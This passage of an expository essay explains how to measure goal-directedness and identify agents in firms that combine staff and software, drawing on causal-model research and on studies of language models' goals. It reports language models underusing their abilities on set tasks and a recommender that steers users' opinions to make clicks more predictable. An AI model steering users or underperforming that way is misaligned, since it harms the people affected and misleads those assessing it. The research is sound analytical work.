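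Means and ends remain hard to tell apart. If a system's decisions affect a final outcome only through an intermediate one, so that they give no further information about the final outcome once the intermediate one is known, the system scores at least as high for pursuing the intermediate outcome as for pursuing the final one. For example, a lender whose decisions affect its profit only through repayments will score at least as high for pursuing repayments as for pursuing profit, even if the analyst has recorded both.

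### When the score comes from one part

The firm's score of 0.193 may not show that the firm as a whole pursues well-fitted rents. The scores of its parts, and of the firm with a coin flip replacing one part, suggest a less impressive explanation.

| What sets the rent | Rents that fit | MEG |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 90% | 0.368 |
| Manager's own judgement alone | 60% | 0.020 |
| Whole firm | 80% | 0.193 |
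| Firm, with a coin in place of the manager's judgement | 77% | 0.150 |
| Firm, with a coin in place of the software | 53% | 0.002 |

The software alone scores nearly twice as high as the firm. Replacing the manager's judgement with a coin flip lowers the firm's score by less than a quarter, while replacing the software removes almost all of it. Most of the firm's score therefore comes from the software, and the firm would score higher if the manager followed every proposal.

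A system can also score higher than any of its parts. Suppose three employees each judge the market correctly 80% of the time, make their mistakes independently, and set the rent by majority vote. Each scores 0.193 alone, but the vote is right 89.6% of the time and scores 0.359. This shows that voting contributes something, but not that the three employees make up one agent, since each may want the same thing.

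Anyone who reports a score for a company should also report the scores of its main parts. If one vendor's software accounts for nearly all of the company's score, then a claim about the company's goal is largely a claim about the software, and it may stop being true when the vendor's contract ends.

MEG also compares a goal's predictions with pure chance, which is easy to beat. Suppose another landlord charges high rents every summer and low rents every winter out of habit, in a town where demand is strong in 80% of summers and weak in 80% of winters. Scored against demand, he too gets 0.193, even though the rule "high in summer, low in winter" would predict his rents perfectly. This is a good reason to test a few simple rules alongside the goal, as Orseau and colleagues do.

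For real companies, getting the data is often harder than applying the formula. MacDermott and colleagues warn that MEG can't be computed from observation alone, because it requires knowing what would have happened under other policies. A lender doesn't learn whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, so an analyst has to estimate this before calculating the lender's MEG.

### Measuring goals in language models

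Mixed systems increasingly include language models, which are easier to experiment on than companies. MacDermott and colleagues warn against scoring a model on the text it produces, because any deterministic policy gets the maximum score when it is scored on its own actions. The experiments instead give the model a task whose result researchers can check separately.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, wanted to separate what a model can do from how far it uses that ability for the goal it has been given. Their measure is

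(actual result − result of random choices) / (result with full use of its abilities − result of random choices).

A model with poor abilities can thus score 1 by using them fully. The letting firm's average score is 0.6. That average would be 0 if rents were set at random and 0.8 if the manager always followed the software, so the firm scores 0.6/0.8 = 0.75.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in a simulated world of three to five wooden blocks. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but every measurement had a random error of about 10%. In a separate test, the model only had to estimate the height of one block. Everitt and colleagues used the errors from that test to simulate how tall a tower the model would build if it measured as carefully as it could. In other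 tasks, the model had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes with random disturbances and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia. The researchers ran each task 30 times per model for each number of blocks.

Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. All of the models took fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably measure them again, but didn't. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but it still performed well below what its abilities allowed.

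These models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The models kept roughly the same ranking across tasks, a more lasting result that suggests the measure picks up a fairly stable trait. But every task involved stacking blocks, and the measure covers only the goal in the prompt. A model trained to give short answers may have been pursuing brevity, which the measure would miss.

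The measure also assumes that the model or person understands how the steps fit together. The letting firm's 0.75 might reflect a manager who doesn't care much about fitting rents, or one who cares a great deal but doesn't know how accurate the software is.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looks inside a model to try to tell mistaken beliefs from a lack of interest in the goal. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B had to find its way to a goal square in grids of different sizes. It made the best move 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. Rotating or mirroring a grid made no significant difference.

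The researchers then trained a second, small network to reconstruct the model's internal map of the grid from its activity. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. Many of the errors could therefore come from an inaccurate map, although with only four possible directions, some wrong moves would match by chance. Changing the activity at a single layer did not change the model's moves, so it isn't clear that the model acts on the reconstructed map.

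When the grid contained a key and a locked door, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it towards the key. They suspect the model had learned from games that keys mean progress. Software in a company may also bring in tendencies like this that nobody there intended.

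The most direct evidence of goals inside a model comes from Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*. They gave Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B, a coding model, lists of two to four small programming jobs, such as checking whether any word in a list is a palindrome. They found 122 attention heads (components that bring in information from earlier text) whose output indicated which job the model would do next. At the indentation, three tokens before the job's code began, a description derived from these heads matched the job more than 90% of the time. When they copied the heads' output from a Python program into a C++ program, the model usually did the same job in C++.

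Blocking those 122 heads hardly affected the model's work, but blocking a wider set of 250 damaged it badly, so the information seems to have backups. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model keeps going back to the instructions as it writes, compares them with what it has written so far, and does whatever is left, rather than carrying its goal along. If they are right, this model's goal depends on the written task as much as on anything stored in the network. In a company, that would be a reason to count whoever can edit the instructions as part of the system.

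### In the eye of the beholder?

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. On this view, a score like MEG only measures how well a formal model fits a system, and the choice of model brings in assumptions that fail outside toy examples.

Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's cases are less damaging to MEG than they look. A mouse does equally well whatever it does if its maze has no cheese, or if it will fall into a black hole whichever way it turns. Rajcic and Søgaard object that random behaviour then looks the same as the best behaviour. MEG gives both mice a score of zero, which seems right if one reads the score as evidence, because the mice may want cheese very much but nothing they do in such a maze could show it.

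Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that another network could not tell from the raw weights which task each had learned. They conclude that networks don't encode goals directly. But Sen Sharma and colleagues succeeded by reading a model's activity while it worked, so the failure may have more to do with examining raw weights than with whether networks encode goals.

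Rajcic and Søgaard's point about several agents is more serious for mixed systems. If two mice compete for the same cheese, what is best for one depends on how the other will behave. Only their best policies depend on each other if they move at the same time, since neither can react to the other's move, although Rajcic and Søgaard describe the resulting causal model as circular. Game theory has tools for finding such policies, but, as they point out, the computation grows exponentially, and it can quickly become too large to carry out. If rival landlords respond to the letting firm's rents, an analyst who treats them as a fixed part of the environment may get the firm's score badly wrong.

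Dennett's is still the best reply to Rajcic and Søgaard's main claim. A score describes the fit between a model and a system, but once somebody has chosen the model, the fit is a fact about the world, like the train passenger's speed. Dennett also accepted that two rival interpretations may sometimes predict a person about equally well, and thought that this too could be a matter of fact. There is less disagreement here than Rajcic and Søgaard's title suggests, because they don't object to using such measures as practical tools, provided that people state the assumptions and keep to suitable settings.

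Goals are hard to pin down in detail. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece, any piece, or just an end to its hunger. A letting firm may be trying to fit its rents to demand, or to copy the rents of a competitor who judges the market well. Both goals may predict the same rents for years, in which case no score from those years will tell them apart. MacDermott and colleagues concede that MEG covers only the circumstances in which somebody has observed the system, and suggest that interventions might distinguish true goals from ones that merely happen to fit. Finding out which goal the letting firm has would require a period in which the competitor misjudges the market.

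## Testing whether the system adapts when consequences change

The landlord who charges high rents every summer out of habit scores as well as the letting firm, because summer demand in his town is usually strong. Suppose a university opens there and most people start looking for flats in winter instead. A landlord who was trying to fit his rents to demand would switch to charging more in winter once he noticed, but this one will go on charging high rents in summer, when demand is now low.

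Kenton and colleagues use this difference to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. By this definition, the rock in the pipe is not an agent. They argue that measuring how well a goal compresses a system's behaviour can miss this, because the measure is based only on what the system actually does, and the rock's behaviour fits the goal perfectly. Compression also works poorly for a system with only two options, because its policy is already too short to compress much further. This was the problem with the letting firm, where the odds were only 5 to 1.

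### A mouse on ice

Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy. It ends up where it meant to go with probability p = 0.75, and otherwise slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70,

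and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.30.

Suppose an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is on the right only 10% of the time, and the mouse learns this over many runs. A mouse that wants the cheese will start going left. It would also start going left if the cheese stayed where it was but the ice carried the mouse the wrong way three times out of four. If both changed at once, the mouse would keep going right, because the changes cancel out.

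The numbers p and q describe how one event depends on another, such as where the mouse ends up given its choice, rather than events in a single run. Kenton and colleagues give each such dependence its own variable, called a *mechanism variable*. The mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese each have one, and the mechanism variable for the choice is the mouse's policy. An agent then shows up in the causal model as an arrow from one mechanism variable to another, because the policy changes when q changes.

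Pushing the mouse to the left on one run changes its position, but it doesn't change any mechanism or give the mouse a chance to adapt. To change a mechanism, the experimenter has to alter the ice or the cheese on every run.

A rule about cheese can affect a rule about choosing through the chooser's experience. In another example, a program repeatedly picks one of several slot machines. Its policy in the second round depends on which machine it picked in the first and what it won, and its winnings depended on the machine's payout rule. If a modeller leaves out the first round's pick and winnings, the diagram still has an arrow from the payout rule to the program's policy. In a company, the experience might be last quarter's accounts.

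### Finding the decisions and the goals

Kenton and colleagues turn the definition into a procedure that starts with a list of variables and the results of experiments on them. For the mouse, it goes like this:

1. Change one mechanism at a time while holding everything else fixed, and record what responds. The mouse's policy responds to changes in the ice and in the cheese. Neither the ice nor the cheese responds to changes in the policy.
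2. Cut the links that lead onward from each thing the policy responds to. If a coin toss decides whether the mouse gets the cheese, wherever it ends up, the mouse no longer has any reason to respond to changes in the ice. Its position was only a means. The cheese has nothing downstream of it in the model, so the mouse still responds to changes in the cheese.
3. Cut the links that lead onward from the choice. If the mouse's choice no longer moves it, changes in the cheese should no longer affect its policy.
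4. Label the choice a decision and the cheese a goal, because the policy responds to the cheese for its own sake and only while the choice has effects. Decisions and goals that such links connect belong to the same agent.

It is useful to test whether an organisation still changes its policy when the choice has no effect, because organisations often revise their policies for reasons unrelated to the consequences. Suppose the letting firm changes its rents when the market changes, but would also change its figures in a town where a tribunal sets all rents and ignores them. The firm might only be copying head office's latest circular.

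The full procedure requires many tests. The mouse example has six variables, three for events and three for mechanisms, which makes 30 ordered pairs to check. Ruling out a link between two of them means trying every combination of settings for the other four. For a company with twenty variables and their mechanisms, checking one pair would take up to 2³⁸ combinations, about 275 billion, even if each variable had only two settings. Quicker methods exist, but they require further assumptions. Kenton has also suggested merging variables to save work. He expects that this would rarely hide the presence of an agent but might change how many agents there seem to be, though he had no results to confirm it.

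### What has to be true for it to work

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure gives the right answer under five assumptions. In plain words, they are:

1. Every agent can affect something it values through its own decisions. Its decisions and goals hang together as one group, and no other agent shares them.
2. Every agent chooses a best response whatever the experimenter changes, so it must also find out about the changes.
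3. When two policies do equally well, an agent always breaks the tie in the same way, so it never switches without a reason.
4. Only an agent's policy responds to another mechanism for the sake of what that mechanism produces.
5. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its direct causes in any way she likes.

If all five hold, and the experimenter knows the result of every possible intervention, the procedure correctly classifies every variable as a decision, a goal, or neither, and identifies which decisions and goals belong to the same agent.

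The proof that the test finds every decision starts with a decision that has two options, 1 and 0, and affects something the agent values. The experimenter makes each variable on the path from the decision to that outcome copy the one before it, so that choosing 1 yields a value of 1 and choosing 0 yields 0. The agent chooses 1. The experimenter then reverses the last link, and the agent switches to 0, which shows that its policy responds to the goal. When she disconnects the decision from its effects, both options yield the same value and the agent has no reason to switch.

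The proof that the procedure finds nothing else is less impressive, because it relies on the fourth assumption, that only an agent's policy behaves like this.

Real organisations will break most of these assumptions. The letting firm's manager breaks the second even in normal times, because she would do better to follow the software every time. The procedure can still find a decision under weaker conditions. The model has to include the goal or an intermediate step towards it, and the goal has to matter enough to shape behaviour. The experimenter has to be able to make changes that alter the best policy, and the system has to be able to respond to them. Under these conditions alone, the procedure may also identify decisions where there are none, so a positive result needs further checking.

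### Thermostats and the people who maintain them

A thermostat or a trained policy that no longer learns passes the test only when considered together with the process that made it. Kenton and colleagues consider it an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

In the comments on Kenton and colleagues' post about their paper, one reader asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. A co-author replied that the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it inherits its agency from evolution, much as the thermostat inherits its agency from its designers. The co-author contrasted such cases with "proper agents", which can adapt without anyone redesigning them, but described these thoughts as half-developed. Another commenter, Roman Leventov, objected that most people think of an agent as a physical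 thing, and that a thermostat combined with the history of its design is a strange one.

When judging a mixed system, whether its makers can still change it matters more than whether they would have designed it differently under other conditions. A thermostat's designer who died thirty years ago would have designed it differently for a different heater, but he can't change it now. A vendor with a contract to retrain a lender's software every quarter probably will adjust it if its consequences change. The definition treats the two cases alike, but only the second gives us reason to expect the system to change in the next year. A regulator should therefore include in the system only those makers who can still change the product.

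Often only the staff adapt. Suppose a benefits office uses a fixed program to flag suspicious claims, and a change in the law entitles many of the flagged people to benefits. If the program keeps flagging them but the caseworkers learn to disregard those flags, the office has adapted. An auditor who examined only the program would conclude that the office was still pursuing the old target. The office's ability to adapt depends on whether caseworkers have the time and authority to overrule the program, so an instruction to accept its flags could remove that ability without any change to the code.

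People can teach language models things in the prompt, as MacDermott, Fox and colleagues point out in *Agency from a causal perspective*. A model with frozen weights might therefore propose different rents after reading that the market has reversed. Some observers would call this a new policy, and others would call it the old policy with a new input. Either way, a fair test gives the model the same news as the staff.

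### A recommender that learns from its users

Two of Kenton and colleagues' examples involve people as well as software. In one, a recommendation system chooses what to show a user. Some researchers worry that such systems nudge people towards extreme views, because people with extreme views click more predictably. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt et al. analysed the possible remedy of rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, instead of for actual clicks. They concluded that the system would then have no incentive to influence the user, because nothing it shows her can change her original opinions.

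Kenton and colleagues ask where the predictions come from. Companies commonly fit such models to past clicks, including clicks from people whose opinions had already shifted because of what the system showed them. If people began to react differently to recommendations, the company's next model would predict different clicks, and a system trained on those predictions would recommend different things. Its policy would then depend on how its recommendations change people's opinions, and Kenton and colleagues interpret such a system as influencing people in a goal-directed way.

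Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that Everitt et al. probably had another way of predicting clicks in mind. Leventov, who redrew the diagram, also noted that the dependence isn't inevitable if a fixed formula produces the predictions. A diagram of the ordinary variables looks the same in either case, which is why Kenton and colleagues insist on drawing the mechanisms.

The system's goal is still predicted clicks, and changing people's opinions is a means to it. If the company stopped refitting the prediction model to new data, the policy would stop responding to changes in how people's opinions shift. To find out whether a platform is steering its users, one therefore needs to know what data its engineers retrain the model on and how often, as well as what objective they wrote down.

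### A person and a robot with one goal

In the other example, a human and a robot take turns acting. The human knows what she wants, but the robot can only guess from what she does. Both have the same utility function, which depends on what she wants. For instance, if she starts chopping onions, the robot might fetch a pan.

The procedure finds the right links between mechanisms but assigns all the decisions to one agent, because it groups decisions by the goals they serve. Kenton and colleagues count this as a mistake. The case breaks their first assumption because two agents share a goal. They suggest that a later version might tell such agents apart by checking whether the decisions share enough memory to belong to one decision-maker.

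A system can pass the adaptation test without being one agent. This problem will be common in mixed systems, because companies try to give staff and software the same target. If the letting firm's manager and its pricing software both had the firm's score as their only goal, the procedure would classify them as a single agent, even if they coordinated so badly that she ignored every good proposal the software made.

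The procedure can also overlook an agent. Kenton and colleagues describe a case in which one agent's choice affects only a second agent's utility, while the second agent's choice affects the utility of both. The procedure finds the second agent but misses the first. Something similar happens when a worker's effort affects only her boss's results, and the boss sets her pay knowing her usual habits but not how hard she worked on a given day. Her habits affect her pay, but her effort on any single day doesn't, so the procedure would treat that effort as a chance event. Since many people work under roughly these conditions, an analyst who finds few agents in a large company may have missed some.

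### Reversing the letting firm's market

The letting firm has already faced a test of this kind, when the scoring reversed and only 20% of its rents fitted until the manager heard the news. This time, suppose that she hears the news but keeps her habit of following the software two times in three. Her own judgement is right 60% of the time again, but the frozen software's proposals still fit only 10% of the time:

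2/3 × 0.1 + 1/3 × 0.6 = 0.267, or about 27%.

The best available policy fits 90% of rents and scores 0.8 on average, both before and after the reversal. The last column gives the firm's *regret*, which is 0.8 minus its average score.

| What happens after the reversal | Rents that fit | Average score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody notices | 20% | −0.60 | 1.40 |
| Manager knows but keeps her habit | 27% | −0.47 | 1.27 |
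| Manager stops following the software | 60% | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Head office retrains the software, and she follows it two times in three | 80% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Manager does the opposite of every proposal | 90% | 0.80 | 0 |

On a strict reading of the definition, the firm has already adapted at 27%, because its policy has changed in response to the new consequences, even though it would do better by tossing a coin. This all-or-nothing test is too generous here, and a graded measure such as MEG, from MacDermott and colleagues, helps. If we make MEG negative when the firm does worse than chance, the firm's score for the new target rises from −0.193 to only −0.113 when the manager learns of the change. It reaches 0.020 when she stops following the software and 0.193 after retraining.

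Retraining also brings the firm's regret back to 0.20, its level before the reversal. This is good evidence that the firm, including head office, is trying to fit rents to demand and does so about as well as it used to.

The last row shows how far real people are from the agents in the theorem. The frozen software is wrong nine times in ten, so the manager could have reached 90% immediately by doing the opposite of what it proposed. An agent that always chose a best response would have done so. Few managers would think of doing this or want to explain it to head office.

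Her habit also has a drawback that nobody would notice in normal times. Suppose head office is pleased with the software and tells her to follow 95% of its proposals. Before the reversal, this raises the share of fitting rents from 80% to 88.5%. After the reversal, the share falls to 12.5% until somebody retrains the software, however well she understands the new market. A company can look more goal-directed on its past record while becoming worse at pursuing its goal when the market changes.

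### Testing a real organisation

Nobody can reverse the housing market to see how a landlord responds. Kenton and colleagues assume that the observer has experimental data, and leave the question of when ordinary records would be enough to future work. Leventov argued that they had therefore not produced a valid method for finding agents in the real world, because an observer who can't change a mechanism, and sees only the events it produces, could imagine the mechanism to be anything. One of the researchers replied that the experiments are valuable mainly because somebody could run them in principle, which helps people think clearly, and that no algorithm can yet list all the agents in one's surroundings.

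Leventov is right about the full procedure. But a regulator who suspects a lender of keeping out applicants from one district only needs to know whether one policy responds to one kind of consequence. Finding that out is much less work than mapping the lender completely.

She can test some of the software directly by reversing the rewards in a copy and retraining it. The staff are harder to test because they know when they are in an exercise. For them she will usually need a *natural experiment*, in which events outside the lender's control change the consequences of its decisions in one place but not in a similar place.

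Suppose that a government begins to cover most losses on loans in that district, for reasons unrelated to this lender. Approvals there rise from 20% to 45%, while in a similar district without the guarantee they rise from 20% to 25%. The 20-point difference suggests that fear of losses led to many of the refusals. The rise in the first district alone would be weaker evidence, because a lender that was loosening its rules everywhere would also have approved more loans there.

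If approvals hadn't changed, the regulator couldn't conclude that the lender wanted to keep those applicants out. The branch might not have heard of the guarantee, or the scoring software might have been unable to record it. She would have to check emails, training materials and software settings to rule these out. Failing the test is weak evidence against a goal until she knows that the branch had heard of the guarantee and that someone could act on it.

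Natural experiments can sometimes show whether a system pursues something as a means or as an end. If a video platform replaces advertising with subscriptions in one country, an extra minute of viewing there no longer earns money directly. If the platform then stops adjusting to whatever keeps people watching, viewing time was probably a means to revenue. The test is imprecise because people who watch more may be slower to cancel, so viewing time may still affect revenue indirectly.

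One success may also be luck. A firm that reverses its pricing rule at random in one quarter out of four would pass a single test 25% of the time without responding to anything, but it would pass three in a row only once in 64 attempts. Adapting to several modest changes in different directions is therefore better evidence than adapting to one dramatic change. The evidence is also better if the changes happened before anyone was investigating, because a lender that knows it is under suspicion may approve more loans until the investigation ends.

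*Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* (2026) argues against leaving causal conclusions to a language model. It recommends using AI agents to help people understand their data, clarify their assumptions and choose a method, while the causal claims continue to rest on those assumptions, the algorithms and statistical checks. This seems sensible for working out what a company's policies respond to. A model given the lender's files could find the memo that announced the guarantee, but we would still need the approvals in the two districts to tell whether the lender responded.

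### Later work and objections

*Agency from a causal perspective*, a later work by several of the same researchers, treats adaptation as a matter of degree. It proposes measuring how quickly a system adapts, how well it performs afterwards, and how many kinds of change in its environment and how many changes of goal it can handle. On these measures, the letting firm's manager adapts in six weeks, its head office adapts in a quarter, and its regret afterwards is 0.20. MacDermott and colleagues also suggest measuring coherence by checking whether a system's different decisions adapt towards similar goals. If a letting firm set its rents to fit demand but scheduled its repairs to keep one plumber happy, it would be misleading to talk about "the firm's goal" without naming the decision.

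Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, prove that a system able to adapt well to a large enough range of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. They do this by finding the point at which the best policy switches. Suppose a firm must set its rents before it knows demand, and an experimenter makes demand strong in a known share m of months. If demand is strong with probability s in the other months, the overall probability of strong demand is m + (1 − m)s, and high rents are best once this exceeds one half. If the firm switches to high rents at m = 1/3, an outsider can solve 1/3 + (2/3)s = 1/2 and infer that the firm acts as if s were 1/4.

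If the firm's policies are slightly worse than the best ones, the recovered model is slightly inaccurate. The theorem covers only decisions that don't affect the environment on which their results depend, so it wouldn't cover a lender whose refusals made a district poorer and its later applicants riskier. No organisation adapts to every change the theorem requires. Still, the theorem suggests that a company that copes well with many different changes probably has the relevant knowledge somewhere, perhaps divided between its staff, software and files, and an investigator can look for it.

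Adaptation may also fail to show what a system intends, because a policy can respond to an outcome that is only a means to another. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by formally defining the intention behind an action and relating it to the agent's reasons for choosing that action.

Jørgensen and colleagues start with a proposed utility function instead of searching for one. They count a system as an agent with that utility if, however the other mechanisms are set, it adopts a policy that a rational agent with that utility could adopt. Its behaviour must also differ between at least two such settings, which excludes things like the rock. This version suits an investigator who already suspects a particular goal. It also lets her choose the standard of rationality, although Jørgensen and colleagues mainly use best response. The letting firm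 fails the best-response standard even before the reversal. If the standard is only doing better than chance, the firm passes at 60% and fails at 27%.

Leventov's objection to the split between events and mechanisms is harder to answer. Kenton and colleagues let a policy change only between runs. But people can change a policy after one event, and others who know this will take it into account. A letting manager might read one angry letter and set rents differently the same afternoon. An observer can partly address this by using shorter runs, but then she has fewer rents in each run from which to infer the policy.

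Kagan and colleagues object more generally that anyone who infers agency from outward behaviour alone ends up equating the two and can't distinguish an agent from a good imitation. Adaptation is harder to imitate than a past record, because the imitation has to respond correctly to changes it may never have met. But a company could still pass the test by following a manual with an instruction for every change the observer tries. This matters little to a regulator who only wants to predict what the company will do next, unless something happens that the manual doesn't cover.

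## Telling one collective agent from several separate ones

After the letting firm's market reversed, head office retrained the software, and the firm again matched 80% of its rents to demand. The recovery suggests that something in the firm pursues rents that match demand. It doesn't show whether the firm is one agent, or whether the manager, the software and head office each have their own goals and together happen to produce that result.

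Whether a system is one agent or several affects how to change what it does. If a lender that refuses applicants from one district is a single agent pursuing profit, a large enough fine should end the refusals. If the refusals result from a sales team, a risk team and a scoring program, each with its own target, the fine may do little until somebody changes those targets.

Jørgensen and colleagues propose counting a group as one agent when a simpler model, in which a single rational agent makes the decision, predicts the same effects of interventions as a detailed model of the members. Many philosophers also require the members to share intentions or think about one another, but this test depends only on behaviour.

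### When a simpler model gives the same answers

The definition starts with a single decision-maker. Let c stand for how everything else in the system works, including the policies of other agents, and let π(c) be the policy that the decision-maker adopts in that situation. Let R(c) be the set of policies that a rational agent with utility function U could adopt there. The decision-maker is an agent with utility U if

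π(c) ∈ R(c) for every c.

In words, whatever the situation, it acts as a rational agent with that utility might, where "rational" usually means choosing a best response.

An agent is *non-trivial*, unlike the rock in the pipe, if there are at least two situations, c and c′, in which

P(act | observation) under c ≠ P(act | observation) under c′.

The decision-maker must sometimes act differently on the same observation because something else has changed. A landlord who charges high rents every summer, regardless of demand, fails this condition.

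To apply this to a group, an analyst needs a detailed causal model of the members, a simple model of the group, and two translations between them. The first, τ, turns values in the detailed model into values in the simple one, such as three employees' votes into one rent. The second, ω, does the same for interventions, and might turn a bonus for each employee into a change in the firm's utility function. The simple model is an abstraction of the detailed one if

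P(τ(V)) after intervention y = P(V*) after intervention ω(y)

for every y that ω covers, where V stands for the variables of the detailed model and V* for those of the simple one. The analyst can intervene on the members and summarise the result, or translate the intervention and apply it to the simple model, and the probabilities must come out the same. They must also match when nobody intervenes. If either model has several equilibria, both must allow the same set of outcomes.

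The translation ω doesn't have to cover every change to the members. For example, locking the software's proposals at "high" has no counterpart in a model that contains only "the firm". In a *strong* abstraction, though, every possible change to the simple model's workings has at least one counterpart among the members.

### When the whole pursues what neither part does

Actor-critic programs show how the test works. Kenton and colleagues found two agents in these programs at one level of detail and one agent at another. They presented the single-agent model as accurate but didn't prove that it was, and Jørgensen and colleagues supply the proof.

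The actor chooses action 0 or action 1. Action a leads to state 1 with probability s_a and otherwise to state 0. State 0 gives a reward of 1 with probability r₀, and state 1 with probability r₁. The critic predicts the reward for each action. The actor's utility is the critic's prediction for the action it takes, and the critic's utility is −(reward − prediction)², which is highest when the prediction is accurate. Neither has the reward itself as its utility. The critic does as well by correctly predicting certain failure as by correctly predicting certain success.

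The critic's best prediction for action a is the expected reward,

q_a = (1 − s_a) × r₀ + s_a × r₁,

and the actor takes whichever action has the higher prediction. Suppose that s₀ = 0.2, s₁ = 0.7, r₀ = 0.1 and r₁ = 0.9. The predictions are then 0.26 for action 0 and 0.66 for action 1, so the actor takes action 1. If somebody swaps the rewards of the two states, the predictions become 0.74 and 0.34, and the actor switches to action 0.

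A single agent that wanted the reward would compare the same two numbers and make the same choice for any values of s and r. The simple model, with only the action, the state and the reward, is therefore a strong abstraction of the detailed one, and its single agent pursues the reward.

A company could work the same way. Suppose its analysts earn bonuses for accurate profit forecasts, and its manager has instructions to choose the plan with the highest forecast. Nobody's pay depends on profit, but the company as a whole will pursue it. Asking each employee about their goals might not reveal this.

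The result depends on the critic predicting both rewards accurately, which Jørgensen and colleagues assume. The critic's utility doesn't fully guarantee this, because it depends only on the prediction for the action the actor takes. If the critic wrongly predicted 0.1 for action 1, the actor would take action 0, the critic's prediction of 0.26 for that action would be right, and neither would have a reason to change. Similarly, analysts in a company may never find out that a plan they advised against would have earned more.

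The translation also leaves out interventions on the critic. If a bug swapped the two original predictions, the actor would take action 0, expecting a 0.66 chance of a reward when the real chance was 0.26. An agent that wanted the reward and understood its surroundings would still take action 1. So we can use the single-agent model to predict how the company would respond to a new tax, but we need the detailed model to predict what a faulty forecast would do.

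### Why a shared goal is not enough

Members who all want the same thing do not necessarily form one agent. Jørgensen and colleagues give a simple example in which two agents each choose 0 or 1 and receive the same utility: 1 if both choose 0, 2 if both choose 1, and 0 if their choices differ.

The letting firm could face this problem. Suppose its software can send proposals in an old format, with one rent for each building, or a new format, with one rent for each flat. The manager has to set up her spreadsheet for one format and can't use proposals in the other. The table gives the firm's monthly gain, which is the only goal of both the software and the manager.

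| | Manager uses old format | Manager uses new format |
|---|---|---|
| Software uses old format | 1 | 0 |
| Software uses new format | 0 | 2 |

If the software and the manager both use the old format, neither can gain by switching alone, so the old format is an equilibrium. The new format is also an equilibrium. A single agent that controlled both choices would always pick the new format. Because the detailed model allows two outcomes and the single-agent model allows only one, the test doesn't classify the software and the manager as one agent. This avoids the error that Kenton and colleagues' procedure makes with the human and the robot who share a goal.

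Where the pair ends up can depend on how they started. The new format is better for the manager only if the software uses it more than a third of the time, and better for the software only if the manager does the same. Two learners who began by trying both formats equally often would probably settle on the new one, but a firm that has used the old format for years may keep using it.

Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, point out that caring more about each other wouldn't help the players, because their payoffs are already equal and giving weight to the other's payoff changes nothing. They argue that players have to ask "What do we want?" instead of "What do I want?" Each then looks for the best pair of choices and does their part in it. In experiments, virtually everyone picks the better option in this game, so two people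 may well act as one agent where standard game theory can't predict that they will.

Jørgensen and colleagues reach a related result by changing the standard of rationality. If each agent assumes that the other will respond to its choice as well as possible, both choose 1, and the single-agent model becomes a strong abstraction. The number of agents can therefore depend on how the members reason as well as on what they want.

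Software doesn't always coordinate as easily as people do. In *GT-HarmBench* (2026), pairs of language models would both gain from choosing the same option, but each preferred a different one. Without communication, they chose the same option in only 47% of cases, about the rate expected by chance. In *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026), pairs of simulated AI players settled on a safe option that was worse for both, while most pairings that included a simulated human settled on the better one.

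Training can make models fail to coordinate. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on the American convention of pulling over to the right for emergency vehicles and another on the Indian convention of pulling over to the left. Together, the two copies failed to clear the road in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the extra training. GPT-3.5 is an old model, but the failure came from incompatible habits, which more capable software could also have.

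Members can often coordinate just by communicating. If they want exactly the same thing, one can announce what it will do and the others can follow, as Hammond and colleagues note, because nobody has a reason to lie. Communication is less reliable when a member who breaks an agreement still gains from the others keeping it. Gold and Colman discuss a game in which two hunters can catch a stag together or chase hares alone. A hunter who plans to chase hares still does better if the other goes after the stag, so she has reason to promise cooperation whatever she plans to do, and her promise is no evidence that she will cooperate.

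The letting firm can solve this more easily because head office can order both changes for the same Monday. If head office always picks the better pair of formats, the firm passes the test when the boundary includes head office, although the software and the manager alone do not.

### Five countries voting on pollution

Real groups will rarely match a single-agent model exactly, so Jørgensen and colleagues also measured how close a match could be. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, 99 in the smallest country and 412 in the largest. Each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen of country c has the utility function

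a × q_c − b × q_c² − d × Q²,

where q_c is the country's own pollution and Q is the total for all five. The number a measures how much the citizen benefits from pollution, b how quickly the benefit tails off, and d how much the global total harms him or her. Jørgensen and colleagues drew the three numbers at random for each citizen. They then intervened by lowering citizens' values of a by varying amounts, as a tax or a campaign might.

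In the detailed model, the citizens are the agents, and the result is an equilibrium among all 1,000 of them. The simple model has five agents, one for each country, with utility functions of the same form:

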